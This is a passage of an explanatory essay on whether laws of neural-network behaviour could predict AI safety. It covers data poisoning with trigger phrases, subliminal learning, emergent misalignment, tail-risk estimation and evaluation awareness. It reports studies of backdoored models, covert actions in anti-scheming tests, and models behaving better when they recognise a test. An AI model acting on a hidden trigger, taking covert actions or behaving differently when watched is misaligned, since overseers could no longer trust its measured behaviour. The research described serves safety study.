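The super weight sits in an early layer, where it amplifies a signal that is already large. Residual connections then carry the huge signal through all the later layers at the same strength, whatever the prompt. The super weight helps to hold down the probability of very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81 per cent. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9 per cent. Restoring the huge signal by hand while leaving the weight out recovered only about 40 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

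This effect doesn't shrink with model size in the models tested. Subramanian and colleagues found that removing super weights multiplied perplexity by 3,663 in OLMo-1B and by about 4,400 in OLMo-7B, which has over five times as many weights. They saw the same collapse in three other models but not in a further five, and concluded that the effect isn't universal. But they chose which weights to remove from those five by magnitude alone. Llama-7B's super weight isn't its largest weight, and Yu and colleagues found it by looking for spikes in the network's signals. The five models may therefore have super weights that the search missed.

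Better evidence for exceptions comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for signal spikes in four such models and removed the weights that caused them. Three of the models still wrote coherent text. The fourth, Qwen3-MoE, produced strings of asterisks after losing three of its tens of billions of weights. These weights were in the same few experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as crucial. Wesel suspects that most mixture-of-experts models do not develop super weights because their training spreads the work across experts, but has not tested this directly.

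A super weight resembles the longest crack in a brittle solid because a single part determines the outcome, but it is much easier to find, usually with a single prompt. It also plays a similar role in different models. Yu and colleagues found at most six in any model, always in the same type of weight matrix and nearly always in an early layer. Removing one provides little evidence about robustness to the seed, which concerns only the weights that training produces.

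### Words that nearly tie

A model's output can change even when its weights stay the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The processors that run language models add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on how many requests they are handling at once. As *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains, formats with fewer digits make these errors larger.

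The errors usually have no effect on the text. But when two words have almost the same probability, a tiny error can change which one is more probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how this can change everything the model writes afterwards, even if it always picks the most probable word. If such a change happened on average once in a thousand words, two runs of the same prompt would give identical 100-word answers about 90 per cent of the time, but identical 5,000-word answers less than 1 per cent of the time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that the versions can differ in facts as well as phrasing.

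Here the effect grows with the length of the text, regardless of the network's size. As in a chaotic system, the exact sequence may be unpredictable while its statistics are stable. A law about how often a model answers correctly could therefore hold despite these errors, but it couldn't predict the result of one long task.

### A fixed number of documents

Changes to the training data test robustness more directly, because training itself produces the altered weights. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents. These were meant to make a model write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The larger models trained on proportionally more ordinary text. The study used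 three seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If success had depended on the documents' share of the text rather than their number, the largest models would have needed about 5,400 documents. The effect of a fixed number of documents did not change noticeably over this range, so it resembles a marginal change.

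Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. Training on ordinary text may also do little to weaken the response, because that text doesn't contain the trigger.

The number of corrupted examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned a chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, so it need not be permanent. The results don't establish what happens in models with more than 13 billion weights. The corruption would barely change the average loss on ordinary text.

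### Preferences passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and others reported that a language model can pass on a preference to another model through data that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. The student then named cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student had started from different weights.

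A short calculation shows why shared starting weights could matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small amount ε in the direction Δ, a list with one number per weight. For any input, let g be the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight. Multiplying matching entries of g and Δ and adding up the products gives g·Δ, and the teacher's output differs from the original by about ε(g·Δ). A student that copies this output moves its own weights along g, in proportion to the difference. The overlap between its movement and the teacher's is therefore proportional to

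ε(g·Δ) × (g·Δ) = ε(g·Δ)²

which can't be negative, even if the input has nothing to do with animals. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that, when the overlap is positive, a small enough step brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's. A student with different starting weights has different slopes, g′. The overlap then contains (g·Δ)(g′·Δ), which can be positive or negative.

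Shared starting weights help subliminal learning but are not essential to it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students from Pythia models with 160 million weights. They compared each student's probability of naming the teacher's animal with that of control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
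|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

Preferences also passed between models with different starting weights, but usually far more weakly than between models with the same starting weights. When students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities instead of sampled numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Some of that transfer can be explained by the probabilities for animal names, which were included in the list. Leaving these names out of the comparison reduced the transfer sharply.

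Tang and colleagues also tested whether the order of the numbers transmitted the preference. They generated new lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in the Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in four OLMo models. So in some models, an aggregate property of the data, the frequency of each number, accounts for much of an effect that seemed to depend on hidden detail.

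The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. One model named wolves about 9 per cent of the time before training and 50 per cent afterwards, but only 13 per cent if the test omitted a standard opening instruction used in training. The effect also depended on the size of the add-on, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) did find the effect under full training when the teacher was given its preference in another way, but it used only one seed. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer under full training. "Artifact" is therefore too strong, but predicting the effect requires knowing many details of the training.

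### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In subliminal learning the student acquires the teacher's trait, but fine-tuning can also produce behaviour much broader than anything in the training examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect, which the researchers call emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws, with no comment on the flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, 20 per cent of its sampled responses were also misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned responses.

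Models trained on secure code did not behave like this. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. *Emergent Misalignment*, the team's first report of the effect, stresses this second control. The code was the same, so a small change in the surrounding request determined whether the training had broad effects.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions and on the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues' figure was 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions. Betley and colleagues found the behaviour nearly absent in weaker models and present in about half of the answers from the newer GPT-4.1. The effect seems to grow with ability, but the type of training data also matters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*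 (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports rates of 27 to 35 per cent in a model with only 3 billion weights after it was trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

### A few shared directions

These cases show that a network's behaviour as a whole can depend on small details. A macroscopic theory could still work if the changes that matter act through a few quantities that the theory can track. Emergent misalignment is the best evidence that they do.

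A direction is a fixed pattern of change in a network's internal signals. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that safe behaviour on many topics depends on shared directions, so that training on one topic can disturb it on others. Haseeb and Tahir cite earlier work in which Anna Soligo and others found similar directions in separately fine-tuned misaligned models and used them to suppress the misbehaviour across models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) isolates a representation of general misalignment that developers could monitor.

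To find the parts of the network responsible, Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention component, by how far each pushed the signals in the misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three of their fine-tuned models. They replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 39 to 23 per cent for the medical model, from 51 to 13 for the financial one and from 42 to 11 for the sporting one. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

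Nadaf found shared directions before any harmful training. Nadaf gave an ordinary model with 14 billion weights the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. For each of four topics, Nadaf kept the four directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, that best captured the difference. The sets for different topics overlapped by 51 per cent, compared with 0.08 per cent expected by chance. Removing the shared directions from the signals throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 28 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced up to 45 per cent misaligned answers without any fine-tuning.

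This is close to what a macroscopic theory needs, which is a few measurable quantities whose changes affect behaviour on many topics. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so they affect more than general misalignment. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on code, the insecure version led to misaligned answers 2 to 5 per cent of the time and the educational version 5 to 8 per cent, the opposite order to what Betley and colleagues had found.

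These changes are also only partly predictable. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would shift the model's preference for misaligned answers to each of 75 groups of prompts. The calculated shifts correlated at nearly 0.8 with the actual shifts after as many as 375 steps, but mostly because some prompts are easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise report that a model's signals before fine-tuning help predict which questions will later get misaligned answers. They stress that the misalignment is broad but uneven, so a single measure of it would miss much of the pattern.

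Haseeb and Tahir compared fine-tuned models that all began as copies of one pretrained model, as did the models in Nadaf's experiments. The directions these models share may therefore come from that pretraining. To test whether the directions depend on the random seed, researchers would have to repeat the experiments on separately pretrained models.

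## Would laws of behaviour hold for systems and situations not yet tested?

A law of behaviour would be most useful if developers could use it to predict how networks they hadn't yet trained would behave, or how a network would respond to requests that no tester had tried. Both uses extend the law beyond the data that support it. In physics, researchers can often tell roughly where an effective theory will fail. Researchers disagree about whether this could also be done with a theory of neural networks, and about whether such a theory would cover the behaviour that matters most for safety.

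### What learning mechanics would predict

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and 12 others published in April 2026, argues confidently for learning mechanics, a proposed theory of averages such as the loss. The paper cites five kinds of evidence: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, empirical laws such as scaling laws, rules for choosing training settings, and similarities between separately trained networks. It adds that networks are unusually easy to study because researchers can record every weight at every step and repeat a run with one change. It attributes the difficulty of developing a theory to the complexity of networks rather than to hidden information.

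One of its examples concerns the learning rate, η. Suppose the loss in some direction is ½hd², where d is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. The slope is hd, so one training step changes the distance from d to

(1 − ηh) × d

With η = 0.01 and h = 150, the new distance is −0.5d, so the weights overshoot the minimum but end up closer to it. With h = 250 it is −1.5d, and each step takes them further away. The boundary is at h = 2/η, which is 200 here. In experiments with three architectures, each trained on its whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed close to it. This happens because real loss surfaces aren't exactly quadratic, and growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. A developer can calculate 2/η in advance without knowing the weights, but can't use it to predict what the network will say.

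Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that the success of deep learning is recent, that many more people now work on it, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They concede that today's theories describe networks far simpler than language models, but think partial theories can still be useful, as the rules for learning rates already are. Another objection is that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. They reply that people will still have to oversee those systems, and that a theory people can read would help.

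The objection most relevant to safety is that a theory of training is too fine-grained to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues respond by distinguishing three levels of study. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the mechanisms inside trained networks, would be its biology. The study of a model's abilities, personality and goals would be its psychology. They expect all three to be necessary, with mechanistic interpretability connecting the other two.

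This reply narrows the claim considerably. A law about how often chatbots refuse dangerous requests would belong to psychology, so learning mechanics could meet its goals without providing one. Simon and colleagues also want to state explicitly where the theory breaks down. Theorists can't yet do that numerically for realistic networks, because they can't calculate how far a given network is from its infinitely wide limit.

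### Doubts about its usefulness

*Quick paper review*, a post on the Alignment Forum, finds a stronger case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer thinks the field has mostly explained known regularities. The main exception is the rules for scaling training settings, including µP, but engineers could have found these by experiment or from very simple models. The reviewer sees no hope that learning mechanics will reveal the algorithm inside a particular network or serve as a rigorous auditing tool.

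Days later, the same reviewer found parts of the work on infinite width and depth more interesting than expected and wrote *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The objection about auditing still applies, because an auditor has to judge one model rather than the average of many.

In the comments on *Quick paper review*, another reader suggested that such sophisticated theory explains so little about the largest models because the important complexity is in the data. The reviewer replied that generalisation has to depend on the learner as well. Simon and colleagues likewise want a theory that covers both the data and the learner. A law fitted to models trained on one kind of text may therefore need new constants for another kind, as scaling laws do.

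Others think safety requires theory. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI with the steam engine, which its builders needed to understand scientifically to prevent disasters. The comparison also shows why a theory of averages isn't enough. Such a theory can predict steam pressure, which is an average over an enormous number of molecules, but whether a boiler bursts at that pressure depends on its weakest seam.

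### Requests chosen because they break the law

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that when models receive billions of queries a day, even very rare failures occur. Suppose a tester tries a million random requests and sees no harmful answer. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, or 3,000 harmful answers a day for a model that receives a billion daily requests. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), measuring a behaviour with probability p may take about 1/p samples.

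This calculation assumes that requests in use resemble those in the test. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study very small probabilities because a change in the inputs can make them much larger. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains a certain phrase, which appears in one in a billion test requests. If users share the phrase until it appears in one in a thousand requests, the misbehaviour becomes a million times more common, although the model hasn't changed.

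*The Alignment Trap* (2025) calls average-case analysis "a dangerous comfort" for advanced AI. It contrasts AI with quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. Quicksort usually needs a few tens of millions of comparisons to sort a million items, but the simplest version can need about 500 billion. Programmers accept this because the worst case is rare and only makes the sort slower. The paper argues that a single failure of an advanced system could be catastrophic, and that a more capable system would be better at finding rare ways to fail.

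Whether a law holds in untested situations depends mainly on whether anyone, or anything, is searching for exceptions. The wave formula would fail if all the molecules in a tank happened to move upwards at once, but nobody can arrange that. Someone who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot, however, can try thousands of prompts and keep the one that works. A law about average requests doesn't cover requests chosen because the law fails on them.

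Worst-case guarantees would cover such requests, but they are hard to obtain. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), formal verification, which proves that a system meets a specification, scales poorly and requires assumptions about the system's environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems but can miss rare events. A guarantee over every possible input may also be unattainable, since a chatbot that handles a very wide range of requests probably gives a harmful answer to at least one. Developers would then have to limit the inputs that the guarantee covers, which again requires an assumption about how people will use the system.

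*AI and World Models* (2026) goes too far in arguing that any theory of a large network would be a vast catalogue of facts depending on billions of weights, and that a network which passes a test case has passed that case "and nothing more". If a network passes 1,000 cases drawn at random from real user requests, its failure rate on such requests is probably below 0.3 per cent. Scaling laws also predict the average loss of new models without a catalogue of their weights. But the argument is sound for situations that differ from the test in ways nobody has sampled.

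### Calculating rare behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, wants to estimate rare behaviour from a network's structure instead of waiting for it to appear. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that training for good average performance may not control the probability of harmful rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how structure could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

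10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating each of the three conditions separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas seeing one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But the estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. An estimation method therefore has to use the network to determine how the conditions are related.

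Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, have done this for simple networks with random weights. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances and higher cumulants of the signals in each layer in turn. It uses the actual weights of one network but never runs an input through it. In wide layers a few cumulants are enough, because sums of many small terms are close to normal. For a network of width n and fixed depth, with a sufficiently small target error ε, the times needed grow as

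sampling: n²/ε²  cumulants: n/ε²

The proof covers units whose output is a polynomial in their input. Experiments used more common units, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. There the method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven powers of ten, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on a power of the ratio of depth to width, the same ratio that controls Roberts and Yaida's expansion.

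Those results are for untrained networks. Training creates relationships between weights, and a few cumulants may miss them. Wu and Hilton compared two ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in small trained transformers. One searched for inputs that produced the output and corrected the estimate for the bias this introduced. The other extrapolated from the network's internal signals. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search method did best.

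ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation roughly no longer than its list of weights. It also conjectures that an algorithm given this explanation could estimate the network's average outputs at least as accurately as sampling in the same time. ARC hopes to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure. Finding the explanation might take as much computing as training the network did, and people might not be able to understand it.

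ARC's method is almost the opposite of an effective theory, which discards most of the microscopic description. The method would keep information about all the weights, and developers would have to repeat the work for each new network. It could reveal rare behaviour in an existing network, for a specified distribution of inputs, but it couldn't predict the behaviour of a network that nobody has trained.

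### Forecasts made before training

The best-known forecast about a model not yet fully trained is OpenAI's prediction of the final loss of GPT-4, a language model it released in 2023. According to its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the final losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

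A factor of 10,000 sounds enormous, but small exponents make this kind of forecast forgiving. If the fitted exponent were wrong by 0.005, the predicted reducible loss would be wrong by a factor of

10,000^0.005 ≈ 1.05

or about 5 per cent. Outsiders also learned of the forecast and the result at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance.

Forecasts of particular skills have a more mixed record. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another test, in which models judged whether a bet had been wise given the odds, models had been getting worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed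 that trend, so extending it would have given the wrong prediction.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues used model size and the amount of data to predict the loss on a task, then used that loss to predict accuracy. Using small models trained with 1 per cent of the compute needed for the two target models, they predicted the targets' accuracy to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests. On four other tests the average error was 6.9 points. Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

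Most of these forecasts concern tests with right answers. Nadaf's calculation of which prompts would lead to misaligned answers is closer to a forecast about safety, but it was only partly successful.

### Sharp steps under a smooth curve

Some theories hold that a smooth loss curve hides many abrupt gains in ability. If so, skills may be harder to forecast than loss. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a post by a researcher sympathetic to the programme, suggests that predicting the exponents of scaling laws would help to test this view.

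The earlier example, in which skill number k adds 1/k² to the loss until the network learns it, can show what this means for forecasts. Suppose the network learns skill k all at once at time k². By time t it has learned the first √t skills, and the others still contribute

1/(√t + 1)² + 1/(√t + 2)² + … ≈ 1/√t

| Time | Skills learned | Remaining loss | Fall in loss when the network learns the next skill |
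|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.095 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.00995 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.1% |

A developer who plots the loss up to time 10,000 sees a nearly smooth power law and can extend it to time 1,000,000 with little error. But the network scores zero on skill 500 until time 250,000 and succeeds completely afterwards, so extending its early scores on that skill would predict zero forever. To forecast the change, the developer would need the rule that gives the time at which the network learns each skill.

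The average is smooth only because the jumps come at different times. Suppose skills 101 to 200 all depend on one further ability, which the network acquires at time 40,000. The loss then stays at 0.00995 from time 10,000 until time 40,000, when it suddenly halves. Before time 10,000, the curve is the same as in the first case, so a long smooth record doesn't rule out a later jump in the average.

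More sensitive measurements can sometimes give a warning. In the two-weight network from the discussion of training time, the output grows exponentially while it is still too small to notice. If the desired output is 1, the output takes about 3.5 units of time to grow from a millionth to a thousandth, and another 3.5 to reach a half. A test that can detect a thousandth gives a warning halfway through, while a pass-or-fail test shows nothing until near the end. This works only if someone already knows which skill to measure.

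### Models that recognise a test

A water wave travels at the same speed whether or not anyone is timing it, but a language model can behave differently when tested, because test prompts often contain clues that distinguish them from ordinary requests. Researchers call a model's ability to pick up on these clues evaluation awareness. The term requires only that the model's outputs or internal signals distinguish tests from real use, and needn't imply consciousness.

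In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. In tests of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But remarks about being tested became more common in the models' written reasoning, rising from 2 to 20.6 per cent of cases in one experimental run. The researchers found evidence that recognising a test affected behaviour, with models taking fewer covert actions when they treated a situation as a test than when they treated it as real. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests.

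The problem has continued in newer models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports that the model often remarked on being tested during Apollo's preliminary tests. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

To see how this could mislead someone fitting a law, let q be the share of tests that a model recognises. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises and in 10 per cent of other situations. The measured rate is then

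q × 1% + (1 − q) × 10%

Suppose three successive models treat none of their real requests as tests, and so misbehave in 10 per cent of them. If q is 2, 20.6 and 90 per cent for the three models, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 9.8, 8.1 and 1.9 per cent. A developer who extended this trend would expect misbehaviour to disappear soon, even though the rate in real use hasn't changed. Testing more cases of the same kind would only measure the misleading rates more precisely.

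### Including the response to testing

A law could treat evaluation awareness as one of its variables. In the network with two weights, the output alone wasn't enough to predict further training, but adding one more quantity restored closure. Here the extra quantity would be q, and the law would predict behaviour separately for situations the model treats as tests and for those it doesn't. Awareness may itself follow a law. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 models with up to 70 billion weights and reported that an internal measure of awareness grew as a power of model size.

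Using such a law would require measuring q in real use as well as in tests, because a model may mistake a real request for a test. The model's written remarks are an imperfect measure, since it can distinguish the two without mentioning it. Researchers would also have to change the model's awareness of being tested while keeping everything else the same. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 by suppressing internal signals associated with recognising tests, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. But suppressing a signal can disturb other parts of the network, so the rate of misbehaviour measured this way may not equal the rate in real use.

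Developers could check the law by comparing its predictions with a sample of real conversations. This would work for common behaviour, but the sample would have to be very large for rare behaviour. Real conversations would provide no data on an unreleased model or a situation that hasn't yet occurred. For those, developers would have to assume that the relation between awareness and behaviour stays the same from one model to the next, but training that changes how a model responds to tests could alter that relation.
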